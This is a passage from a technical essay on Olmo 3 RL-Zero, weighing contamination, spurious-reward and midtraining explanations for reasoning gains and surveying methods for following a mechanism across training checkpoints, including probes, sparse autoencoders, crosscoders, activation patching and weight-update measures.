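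*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contamination. One of the uninformative rewards it uses is inverted, giving 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one. If a model's test score rises under that reward, the reward cannot have taught it which answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also favours memorization as the explanation and traces it to specific layers of the network. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards. This criterion is too broad, because it also covers questions that the model has merely become more reliable at working out.

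Shao and colleagues offer a different explanation, which does not require leaked test problems. Under the training algorithm's clipping rule, with a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 can rise to 0.12 before it stops contributing to the update. A token at 0.9 would have a limit of 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits its increase. Over many updates with random rewards, this difference favours whatever the model already tends to write. Qwen2.5-Math already tended to reason in code without running it, and the share of responses that did so rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. If answers reached that way are more often correct, accuracy also rises.

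Neither explanation is settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects clipping as the cause and argues that random rewards do less harm to a model that is already accurate, because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. It used training problems from datasets that are not on Alibaba's list of sources for Qwen2.5-Math. But that list is weaker evidence against contamination than a search of the data itself, and the test problems could be contaminated even if the training problems are not.

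*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports large gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model cannot have memorized from a benchmark. This is the strongest evidence that contamination does not fully explain such gains. A gain from random rewards is therefore a reason to suspect contamination, but not proof of it.

### How much the prompt can do

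The choice of prompt can produce a similar illusion, because whether a base model answers a question at all depends partly on the prompt's layout. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested several base models with and without a prompt template, the fixed wording placed around each question. Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a suitable template, but Qwen2.5 models did best without one, answering every time.

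If a researcher measures a Qwen2.5 base model with an unsuitable template, the starting score will be too low, and part of the gain from training with that template will come from the model getting used to the wording. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports an extreme case in which a deliberately irrelevant prompt, without any training, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over Alibaba's default prompt.

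Ai2 tried to avoid this by choosing its prompts according to the base model's pass@k before reinforcement learning. Simple wording worked far better than the format used for the Think model, because midtraining had left out most special formatting. The mathematics prompt asks for a step-by-step solution with the answer on the last line. Ai2 also removed special formatting from the test questions so that they resembled the training prompts. These steps make the starting score fairer, though early gains may still come partly from learning the answer format.

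Mao and colleagues show that instructions can affect training even when the prompt contains no problem to solve. They replaced the questions with random tokens and trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint on them with random rewards. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, accuracy on real test problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction apparently brought out mathematical behaviour that random rewards could then strengthen.

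### How Ai2 removed test problems

For RL-Zero, Ai2 checked the training problems for overlap with the benchmarks and with the pretraining and midtraining data. The second check matters because a model that has already seen a training problem may earn its reward by recalling the answer. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen recall, even if the benchmarks were uncontaminated.

To find test questions in training text, Ai2 built a program called decon. It breaks each test question into short overlapping sequences of tokens and looks for the same sequences in the training documents. When it finds one, it extends the match in both directions until too many sequences fail to match. It then calculates

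overlap = total weight of the question's sequences found in the passage ÷ total weight of all the question's sequences

Short texts need a closer match, and rare sequences carry more weight. Suppose a question has eight common sequences of weight 1 and two rare ones of weight 6, for a total of 20. A passage with both rare sequences and four common ones scores 16/20, or 0.8, while a passage with all eight common sequences but neither rare one scores 8/20, or 0.4. For tests with a question and an answer but no accompanying passage, the question normally counts for 75% of the final score and the answer for 25%.

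Decon compares wording, so it misses reworded problems. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, along with several post-training sets, for "semantic duplicates", training items that amount to the same task as a test item in different words. They found duplicates for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces programming test and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Their reproduction of Ai2's decontamination procedure removed 5.83% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.10% of the MBPP duplicates.

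Some of this overlap is unavoidable. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain such functions. But the overlap can raise scores substantially. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on rewritten items from MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning over stories, at the rate they estimated for natural data. Its score on other MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points.

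They also found at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo 3 Instruct, an error Ai2 has since fixed. RL-Zero used a different dataset, and the search did not cover AIME, so the finding does not directly undermine the RL-Zero mathematics scores, but it shows that exact copies got past Ai2's checks at least once. The 2025 AIME is somewhat less likely to be contaminated because it postdates the latest web pages in the pretraining data, though midtraining data produced later could still contain its problems.

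### Ai2's own random-reward test

Ai2 also ran the experiment that had exposed the problem in Qwen. It trained the Olmo 3 base model on Dolci RL-Zero but gave each rollout a random reward of 0 or 1. Benchmark scores fell or stayed flat apart from random fluctuations. Ai2 takes this as evidence that it had removed the test problems.

The result makes it much more credible that the correct rewards contributed to the improvement in the RL-Zero runs. It is weaker evidence that the training data was uncontaminated. Shao and colleagues had already found that random rewards often failed to help OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models, so a contaminated Olmo model might not have improved either. A more convincing test would add some benchmark problems to the midtraining data and check whether random rewards then raise the score.

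The choice of prompts may also have hidden an effect. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards on two sets of prompts. Training on 100 mathematics problems improved its scores, as in the original experiment, but training on 10,000 varied chat prompts barely improved its MATH score and lowered its score on another competition benchmark. The two sets differ in both size and subject, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Still, Ai2's test used far more than 100 prompts, and a smaller set might have been more likely to reveal an effect.

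Clay and colleagues found that random rewards can seriously damage Olmo 3. When they trained the SFT model with random rewards on 100 mathematics problems, its score on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, fell from 86% to about 32% by step 400, while its general knowledge and instruction-following scores fell by only two or three points. With 10,000 prompts from several domains, all three abilities collapsed at around the same step. A random-reward run is therefore not a neutral baseline. If a feature changes under correct rewards but not under random ones, the change probably depends on the rewards being correct, but a feature that changes only under random rewards may reflect the damage.

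The results also depend on chance. Mao and colleagues gave random rewards to one OLMo 2 checkpoint in eight separate runs. Four runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5% on their arithmetic test, up from 13.5%, while the other four did far worse. Across 12 midtraining checkpoints, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. They also report large random-reward gains for Olmo 3 7B late in midtraining, which seems to conflict with Ai2's flat result. Both results could be correct, because synthetic school arithmetic is much easier than AIME.

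### The base model has already met thinking traces

Even with perfectly clean data, RL-Zero does not show that reasoning arises from reward alone. It skips the stage devoted to imitating thinking traces, but the model it starts from was already trained on a smaller amount of them during midtraining.

The amount of reasoning data in midtraining, or something that came with it, seems to matter. Ai2 ran the same RL-Zero procedure on two early versions of the midtrained base model. In the version with too little reasoning data, response length stagnated and the model did not backtrack or check its answers. The other version learned to write longer responses.

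One likely reason is that a reward can only strengthen a behaviour that sometimes occurs. Clay and colleagues showed this by rewarding models for producing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time before training and 99.9% afterwards. Qwen3-1.7B started at 0.5% and reached only 10%, while Qwen3-8B started at zero and stayed there. Partial credit can overcome this limit. On one AIME problem, a Qwen2.5 model went from 4% to 10% when only the final answer was rewarded, but to 92% when a second model also rewarded correct intermediate steps. But someone had to specify those steps in advance, and the RL-Zero mathematics reward does not reward intermediate steps.

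The same doubt applies to the early experiments with other base models. *SimpleRL-Zoo (2025)*, which applied reinforcement learning to ten base models, notes that the Qwen2.5 models already backtracked and checked their work before this training. Without the pretraining data, nobody outside Alibaba could establish why.

### The comparison that would separate the two

The simplest test would apply identical reinforcement learning to two public Olmo 3 checkpoints, one from the end of pretraining and one from the end of midtraining. But midtraining also added mathematics, code and instructions, so any difference between the resulting models would show the effect of midtraining as a whole.

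To isolate the traces, a researcher would need to repeat midtraining with the thinking traces replaced by an equal amount of other text, ideally covering the same problems without the worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning would then start from both versions, with several random seeds each. The quantity of interest is

effect of traces on RL = (gain from RL with traces) − (gain from RL without traces)

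If the model without traces improved just as much and also began to backtrack, the reward would be mostly responsible. If it improved but never backtracked, the traces would probably be the source of the backtracking, though not of the mathematical skill. Subtracting the starting scores matters because midtraining may raise a model's score without changing how much it can learn from rewards.

Mao and colleagues have run something close to the simpler test, mainly on OLMo 2. They applied reinforcement learning with correct rewards to checkpoints from different points in training and tested them on synthetic school arithmetic. An early pretraining checkpoint gained 0.4 points on average, while the checkpoint from the end of pretraining started at 2.5% and gained 79.5 points. Reinforcement learning can produce a large improvement before any midtraining, at least on easy problems. Random rewards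 added only 4.3 points at the end of pretraining, but 26.8 after the first 5 billion tokens of midtraining.

They also checked whether the later checkpoint did better only because it generated better rollouts. They saved rollouts from both checkpoints, assigned random rewards, and trained each checkpoint on each set, 16 times per combination. On the earlier checkpoint's rollouts, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. On the later checkpoint's rollouts, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively. Since both checkpoints trained on the same text with the same rewards, the difference must lie in their weights. Activation patching between the two checkpoints might locate what midtraining changed, which makes them a promising pair for mechanistic research.

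A more controlled approach is to build the whole training history from artificial tasks. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) uses this approach to measure the separate effects of the three stages. Researchers then know exactly what a model has seen before, but the results may not hold for a model trained on trillions of tokens of ordinary text.

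Nobody appears to have published a version of Olmo 3 with only the midtraining traces removed. The data and code are public, and midtraining is short compared with pretraining, so a well-equipped outside group could train one. Until someone does, the reward could have created a backtracking mechanism that grows during RL-Zero, or the model could have learned it from the midtraining traces before the reward made it more frequent.

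## How researchers follow a mechanism through a series of checkpoints

To find out whether the reward or the midtraining traces gave Olmo 3 its backtracking, a researcher has to follow one mechanism through many saved versions of the model. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a behaviour, such as backtracking or checking an answer, and a set of checkpoints.
2. In one checkpoint, usually the last, find an internal signal that accompanies the behaviour.
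3. Measure that signal in all the other checkpoints on identical text.
4. Alter the signal in each checkpoint and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Plot the signal's strength against the training step and against the reward.

Most of the difficulty is in measuring and altering the mechanism, because a tool that works well on one finished model can produce a false trend across a series of checkpoints.

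### Choosing the behaviour and the checkpoints

Researchers need to define the behaviour in the same way for every checkpoint. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) is a clean example of this design, although it studies outputs rather than internals. It tested 16 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Think on the same 76 tasks, with the same system prompt and judging model. The checkpoints were the SFT and DPO models, 13 points during reinforcement learning (eight of them within the first 350 steps) and the final release. One weakness is the cap of 1,024 on response length. Olmo's thinking traces can be far longer, so the judge probably read many unfinished ones.

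Widely spaced checkpoints can miss the change a researcher wants to study. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, trained small models to play tic-tac-toe by reinforcement learning and saved a checkpoint every 300 steps. The first checkpoint already recognized finished games 97.8% of the time, so the series can't show how that skill developed.

Accuracy alone is a poor guide to which checkpoints to study. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) chose checkpoints using both accuracy on a grammar test and the similarity of middle-layer activations between every pair of checkpoints. In a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model, accuracy mostly levelled off after 33 billion training tokens, but the activations kept changing until 3 trillion.

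The series should also include the model from before the training in question. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2026) maps links between features in one layer of Qwen3 1.7B and features in a later layer that are active together with them. In the base model, the top 1% of the later features received 42.7% of the total link strength. Anyone who measured only the model after reinforcement learning could have reported this concentration as an effect of the training.

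### Why the text must stay the same

Later checkpoints write different traces. If a researcher records each checkpoint's activations on its own output, the comparison mixes a change in the network with a change in what the network is reading. Let m(A, x) be the average strength of a feature when checkpoint A reads text x. For an earlier checkpoint A and a later one B, with their own traces x_A and x_B,

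m(B, x_B) − m(A, x_A) = [m(B, x_A) − m(A, x_A)] + [m(B, x_B) − m(B, x_A)]

The first bracket compares two networks on the same text, and the second compares one network on two texts. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "wait", and reinforcement learning doubles how often the model writes that word without changing how the network processes it. The feature's average strength on the model's own text then roughly doubles, but the first bracket is zero and the whole increase comes from the second.

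Researchers can apply the same split to accuracy. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) had the SFT and final checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct write out their working for 100 addition problems. Each checkpoint then read its own working or the other's and answered.

| Checkpoint that answers | After SFT working | After final-model working |
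|---|---|---|
| SFT | 89% | 96% |
| Final | 91% | 95% |

The final model scores 95 on its own text and the SFT checkpoint scores 89 on its own, a difference of six points. If the text is held fixed at the SFT checkpoint's reasoning, the change of network accounts for two of those points and the change of text for four. If it is held fixed at the final model's reasoning, the network accounts for −1 and the text for 7. Each point is a single problem out of 100, so the safe conclusion is that most of the improvement comes from what the final model writes, and little from how it processes text. The two splits differ somewhat, which is a reason to report both.

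Using each checkpoint's own responses also changes which problems are compared. In Dalton's probing data, every SFT response finished within the token limit, but the final model finished only 116 of 192 test problems, including 16 of the 64 with six-digit numbers. A comparison of all finished responses would therefore include a larger share of hard problems for the SFT model than for the final model.

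Fixed text also has drawbacks. A checkpoint may respond oddly to a trace it would never have written, and fixed text can hide effects that build up as a model writes. When Dalton blocked the model's attention to steps that use a carry, the SFT checkpoint's predictions along a fixed trace changed less than the final checkpoint's. But when both checkpoints wrote their own continuations, with attention to the step that produced the carry also blocked, their answers went wrong at similar rates. Fixed text is the right basis for comparing mechanisms, and researchers can then run the model on its own text to check that the mechanism matters in ordinary use.

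### Linear probes, fixed or refitted

A linear probe estimates the probability that a property is present from a weighted sum of activations:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation at one token, w is the direction the probe learned, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

A fixed probe learns a direction w on one checkpoint and keeps it for all the others, which tests whether that direction carries the information there too. If training moves the information to a different direction, the fixed probe's accuracy falls even though the model still has the information. A refitted probe learns a new w on each checkpoint, which tests whether the information is readable along any direction. Its accuracy can therefore stay level while the representation changes completely. Researchers can distinguish new information from information that has moved by running both probes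 and measuring the angle between successive refitted directions.

Dalton fitted a new probe for every combination of checkpoint, layer, digit column, token position and target, 7,744 in all. At the end of the prompt, probes for an incoming carry averaged 71.1% accuracy in the SFT checkpoint and 73.8% in the final one, compared with 57.3% for always guessing the more common answer. Two thirds of the way through the working, they averaged 57.2% and 60.8%. The two checkpoints look alike at that point mainly because the probes detected almost no information about the carry in either. Dalton trained the probes on at most 192 problems, while the activations had 4,096 dimensions, so more data might have given a stronger signal.

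The token position a probe uses matters because the probe can score well just by detecting what is already in the text. Dalton left out probes for a result digit at the tokens that already contain it. Likewise, a probe for backtracking should take its activations from before the model writes "wait". A probe on the word itself will score well on every checkpoint, including ones with no mechanism for deciding to backtrack.

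Nagar and Tan found a clear case of information that a probe can read but the model does not act on. They showed their models tic-tac-toe boards that cannot occur in a legal game. Probes distinguished these boards from legal ones perfectly at every layer, but the models kept playing ordinary moves.

### One dictionary for every checkpoint, or a new one each time

Probes need a property chosen in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can suggest candidates, because it learns its features without labels:

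f = ReLU(E h + b₁)

ĥ = D f + b₂

The encoder E of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) turns an activation h into a list of feature strengths f, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder D rebuilds the activation from f as ĥ. Training reduces the sum of the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² and a penalty on the number or strength of active features. *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses SAEs and treats each decoder direction as a candidate reasoning behaviour.

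The simplest way to use an SAE on a series of checkpoints is to train it on the base model and apply it unchanged to every checkpoint. Each feature then keeps the same direction throughout, so its strength can be plotted across the series. But the dictionary can't contain a direction that the base model never used. The SAE will represent part of a new mechanism as a combination of unrelated old features and leave the rest in the reconstruction error, h − ĥ.

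Researchers usually look for this problem in the reconstruction error. A common measure, which *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) uses, is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. *SAEPO* (2026) reports encouraging results from a related check. It fed identical mathematics and code rollouts to Qwen3 1.7B before and after reinforcement learning. The base model's SAE still reconstructed the activations well, and 94.3 to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features stayed in the top 1,000.

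Neither figure rules out a new reasoning feature. Backtracking happens at few tokens, so a bad reconstruction there barely changes the average error, and a rare feature never enters the top 1,000. Low error is also weak evidence that a dictionary preserves behaviour. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.08 between error and gain in tool use across 48 trained dictionaries. A more useful check is to compute the error separately for the tokens just before the model backtracks. If it grows there over training but not elsewhere, the old dictionary is probably missing something.

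Researchers can instead train a new SAE for each checkpoint. This can capture new directions, but feature 512 in one SAE has no connection to feature 512 in the next. Matching features by similarity works badly. Chen and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on identical data share only about 30% of their features, so most features would seem to vanish between two checkpoints even if the model had not changed. They also mention a compromise, starting from the base model's SAE and training it a little further at each stage. Feature numbers then still match across checkpoints as long as each feature changes only slightly.

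Researchers must also choose what text to train the SAE on. Nagar and Tan used general web text, because an SAE trained on narrow material can reflect that material more than the model. *From Outcome to Representation* used reasoning traces written by DeepSeek-R1. General text may contain too few examples of backtracking for the SAE to learn that feature.

### Crosscoders: one dictionary learned from several checkpoints

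A crosscoder learns a single dictionary from two or more checkpoints together. Every checkpoint reads the same token, which gives one activation xₖ for each checkpoint k. Each has its own encoder Eₖ and decoder Dₖ, but they share the feature strengths f:

f = ReLU(Σₖ Eₖxₖ + b)

x̂ₖ = Dₖf + bₖ

loss = Σₖ‖xₖ − x̂ₖ‖² + λ Σₖ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢₖ‖

The vector dᵢₖ is the direction of feature i in checkpoint k, and its length ‖dᵢₖ‖ measures how strongly the feature contributes there. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty on using features. For two checkpoints, the share ‖dᵢ₂‖ / (‖dᵢ₁‖ + ‖dᵢ₂‖) is near 0.5 if both have the feature and near 1 if only the later one has it.

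Length does not show whether a feature matters for a task, so Bayazit and colleagues added a causal measure. For a sentence with one right and one wrong continuation, they computed how much the model's preference for the right one falls when the feature's strength is set to zero. They call this the indirect effect (IE) and estimated it from gradients. The relative indirect effect of a feature in checkpoint k is then

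RelIEₖ = |IEₖ| / Σⱼ|IEⱼ|

Researchers trained one crosscoder on checkpoints of Pythia 1B taken after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens. They then compared each feature's share of its total absolute effect at each checkpoint. A feature for the singular noun "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34, so it mattered early, faded and partly returned. A feature for prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. A feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none elsewhere would also have a share of 1, so the shares should be reported with the raw effects. Because the shares use absolute values, they also don't show whether a feature helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another.

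Bayazit and colleagues trained their crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, but the method extends to longer series. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) formulates it for any number of successive models and follows each feature's decoder vector from one model to the next. This shows when a feature changes direction as well as when it grows.

A crosscoder gives each feature one activation pattern for all checkpoints, which is a particular limitation for studying reasoning. If the base model already has a backtracking direction and training teaches the model to use it at different moments, the crosscoder has no natural way to represent that change. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that they can't distinguish a new feature from an old one with a new activation pattern.

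### Old features that look new

Minder and colleagues also found that the standard crosscoder loss makes many shared features look as though fine-tuning created them. They compared Gemma 2 2B, an open-weight model from Google, with its chat version and identified two causes.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty erases a feature from the model in which it is weaker. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and its true length is 1.0 in the later checkpoint and 0.2 in the earlier one. With λ = 0.4, the loss for each checkpoint is (true length − learned length)² + 0.4 × learned length. The loss is lowest when each learned length is 0.2 below the true length, which gives 0.8 and 0. The feature now seems to exist only in the later checkpoint, although the earlier one has it at a fifth of the strength.

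In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one shared concept with separate features for the two models. A shared feature with strength 1 and length 1 in both models adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. Two separate features of strength 1, each with length 1 in one model and 0 in the other, also add 2 if they are active on the same tokens, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

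Their diagnostic, latent scaling, takes a feature that seems new and finds the multiple β of it that best fits the earlier model's activations h:

β_earlier = the β that minimizes Σ‖β f d_later − h_earlier‖²

They compute β_later in the same way and take the ratio β_earlier / β_later. A value near 0 means the feature really is specific to the later model, and a value near 1 means both models have it equally. To distinguish shrinkage from decoupling, they repeat the fit separately on two parts of the earlier model's activations. Shrinkage shows up in the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, and decoupling shows up in the part it did reconstruct.

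The fix is to change how the crosscoder enforces sparsity. BatchTopK drops the penalty on length and keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, so a duplicate takes a place that another feature could have filled. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder marked as specific to the chat model failed the latent-scaling test, while most of the chat-specific features from the BatchTopK version passed.

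They checked the result causally by adding features to the base model's activations and running the chat model's remaining layers on the sum. Over the first few tokens of a response, the half of the BatchTopK features that looked most chat-specific closed 50% of the gap in output probabilities, compared with 6% for the other half. With the standard crosscoder, ranking features by length did not identify the ones that mattered.

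Some problems remain after the correction. Over full responses, the parts of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference as its features did, which is a serious gap for thinking traces of many thousands of tokens. About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that structure a conversation, so a crosscoder trained on Olmo checkpoints from before and after SFT will probably find many new features related to formatting.

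### Transcoder adapters

Crosscoders compare activations, while transcoder adapters model the change in computation. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, focus on the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. They freeze the earlier model's MLP and train a small network T beside it to supply the difference:

MLP_earlier(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_later(x)

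T(x) = D ReLU(E x + b₁) + b₂

They built one for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. They gave each of the 28 layers 8,192 features and trained the features to be sparse while reproducing the later model's outputs and internal states. For an extra term in the training objective, they ran activations from one version through the remaining layers of the other. Without this term, the internal states still looked close, but the outputs differed much more when the researchers mixed layers from the two versions.

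The adapter takes its attention components directly from the later model, so it can't be used to study changes in attention. To measure how much this leaves out, Hu, Ward and colleagues built a hybrid with the later model's attention and the earlier model's MLPs. The hybrid's top prediction differed from the later model's on 28.5% of tokens, compared with 39.2% for the earlier model and 9 to 14% for the adapters. The hybrid also showed little sign of reasoning, which justifies the focus on MLPs for this pair only. Attention may account for more of the change in reinforcement-learning checkpoints, so each pair needs to be tested with its own hybrid.

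An adapter feature marks an input that the later model processes in a new way, but the earlier model may already have represented that input. For example, if a feature activates when a calculation contains a mistake, the earlier model may have represented the mistake without using that representation. Over a long series of checkpoints, separately trained adapters would also have the same matching problem as separately trained SAEs.

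### Testing for cause

One option is to steer the model by pushing its activations along the probe's direction. Dalton did this for carries in addition. If u is the probe's direction at length 1, and μ₀ and μ₁ are the average positions along it without and with a carry, then for a problem with carry c

h′ = h + (μ₁₋c − h · u) u

This moves the activation to where it would typically lie if the carry were the opposite. For example, if the average position is 0.2 without a carry and 0.8 with one, and an activation with a carry sits at 0.7, the formula subtracts 0.5 along u and changes nothing else. Dalton compared the result with pushes of the same size along three random directions. In both checkpoints, the carry direction was no better than the random ones at moving the model towards the predicted answer. The probe had found information about the carry, but changing that information at one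 layer and token gave no control over the answer.

Researchers need to choose the size of a push carefully when they compare checkpoints. Typical activation sizes can change with training, so a push that is large for an early checkpoint may be small for a later one. Hu and colleagues report in their survey that pushing a reasoning model works best after it has finished setting up the problem, and that pushing too hard can return it to its original behaviour.

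Activation patching also works between two checkpoints that read the same text. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced it as cross-model activation patching. It copied the outputs of one group of attention heads from fine-tuned models into Llama-7B, and this alone raised Llama's performance on the task to theirs. A convenient score for a patch is

recovered share = (patched − earlier) / (later − earlier)

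If the earlier checkpoint backtracks after 40% of planted mistakes, the later one after 60% and the patched one after 55%, the patch recovers 0.75 of the difference. Between neighbouring checkpoints at 58% and 60%, a chance variation of one point in the patched checkpoint's rate changes this fraction by 0.5. Patching therefore works best between checkpoints that clearly differ.

A successful patch shows where information takes effect, as *Weight Patching* (2026) points out. It does not show which weights produced it, because the patched component may only pass on what an earlier layer computed. The paper's method copies weights from one model to the other to find that source.

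Dalton used a more elaborate design to ask whether two checkpoints encode a carry in the same way. The lower layers of one checkpoint act as a "writer" and the upper layers of another as a "reader". With m as the reader's preference for the answer that a changed carry would produce,

carry effect = m(activations from a problem with the opposite carry) − m(activations from the same problem)

Both terms involve patching between checkpoints, so subtracting the second removes any disruption this causes. In the main test, on 64 controlled problems, the patch never produced the full predicted answer. Dalton patched only eight tokens at a single layer, so a carry mechanism could still be spread over more tokens or layers.

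Researchers also have to use the same patching method at every checkpoint. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched the attention heads of GPT-2 small on one well-known task and varied how it corrupted the input and scored the output. When it corrupted the input with random noise, it detected six helpful heads using one score, four using another and three using a third. If a researcher changes the scoring between checkpoints, heads will appear and disappear for that reason alone.

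### Changes in the weights

Weights need no test text, so measuring how they change seems simpler. The update sparsity between two checkpoints θ⁰ and θ¹ with n weights is

sparsity = 1 − (number of weights that differ) / n

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that at least 68.5% of weights stayed the same through reinforcement learning in every model it examined. It counted two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, so a very small weight could double and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a tolerance that scales with the weight and still found that far more weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning (36 to 92%) than after SFT (typically 0.6 to 18.8%).

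Much of the sparsity in reinforcement learning's weight updates comes from rounding, so it is weak evidence that training edits only a small circuit. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero training signal at each step, yet about 99% look identical afterward. BF16, the usual number format, can register a change only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.1, that is about 0.0004, while a typical reinforcement-learning update is about 0.000003. The training software adds up updates in a more precise copy, but it takes about 130 in the same direction to change the rounded weight. They cite a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses a more precise format throughout.

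Sparsity depends on the number of steps between checkpoints. More weights will cross the rounding threshold in 150 steps than in 25, even if training proceeds at a constant pace, so sparsity is comparable only between pairs of checkpoints with equal spacing.

Rank measures how many independent directions a change uses. A standard decomposition writes the change in a weight matrix as a sum of simple parts, in order of size:

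ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to inputs along v and adds output along u, with a strength set by σ. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) interprets the first part this way and tracks u₁ across checkpoints. Reversing both u₁ and v₁ leaves the part unchanged, so a researcher should align their signs across checkpoints before plotting, or the curve may show false jumps. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) measures the first part's share of the whole as σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) and finds that it rises early in training.

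Published descriptions of the updates' rank seem to conflict but can both be true. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the updates "sparse but full-rank", while *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) keeps only the first component of each update and preserves nearly all of the gain on the MATH benchmark. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) finds that the first component holds most of the gain but makes up less than half of the total change, so a large change in weights may contribute little to the gain.

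*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* also found that the first part grows along an almost straight line over training. Reasoning may not grow as steadily, because a behaviour may begin only when the change passes some threshold. Weight measurements don't identify which behaviour a change affects, so they are most useful for choosing which layers and checkpoints to examine with the other instruments.

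### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher wants to know when a model began to correct its own mistakes. She prepares 400 partial solutions, half of them with a planted arithmetic error, and runs every checkpoint on all of them. She fits one probe on the final checkpoint to predict whether the text contains an error, and refits a second probe at each checkpoint. She also records how often the model's next sentence corrects a planted error. Finally, she removes the first probe's direction from the activations and measures how much more the correction rate falls than when she removes a random direction. All the numbers below are invented.

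| Step | Refitted probe (%) | Fixed probe (%) | Correction rate (%) | Causal effect (points) | Accuracy on held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78 | 55 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 200 | 88 | 74 | 12 | 1 | 46 |
| 400 | 91 | 86 | 15 | 1 | 50 |
| 800 | 92 | 90 | 34 | 16 | 53 |
| 1,200 | 92 | 92 | 41 | 24 | 54 |

A probe that guessed would be right 50% of the time. The refitted probe's accuracy is therefore evidence that information about errors was present before reinforcement learning and became somewhat easier to read. The fixed probe starts near chance and catches up by step 400, which suggests that the information moved into the direction it occupies in the final model. Neither curve is evidence that the model was using the information at step 400.

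The causal effect supports that claim only from step 800. At step 400 the correction rate is 15%, so removing the direction could not have lowered it by more than 15 points, and a small effect might only reflect the low rate before removal. Dividing the drop by the rate before removal corrects for this. By that measure, the direction accounts for about 7% of corrections at step 400, 47% at step 800 and 59% at step 1,200. The signal was readable by step 400, and the model came to depend on it between steps 400 and 800. The model may still have used a different direction earlier, so she should repeat the removal with the direction refitted at each checkpoint.

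The last column shows why a plot against reward needs care. The training reward comes from whichever prompts the run sampled at each step, and Ai2's filter replaces those the model always solves, so she uses accuracy on held-out problems instead. For Olmo 3 RL-Zero, Ettinger and colleagues also plot reward and response length over training. Length is worth plotting because a feature may follow the length of the trace and be unrelated to its quality.

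Detecting errors can't explain the first ten of the 14 points of improvement, even though the fixed probe's results and held-out accuracy have a correlation of 0.99 in the table. Those ten points came by step 400, when removing the direction still made almost no difference. The mechanism might explain the last four. To find out, she would remove the direction while the final model writes complete answers to the held-out problems and see whether its accuracy falls by about four points.

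## When reasoning mechanisms appear in training

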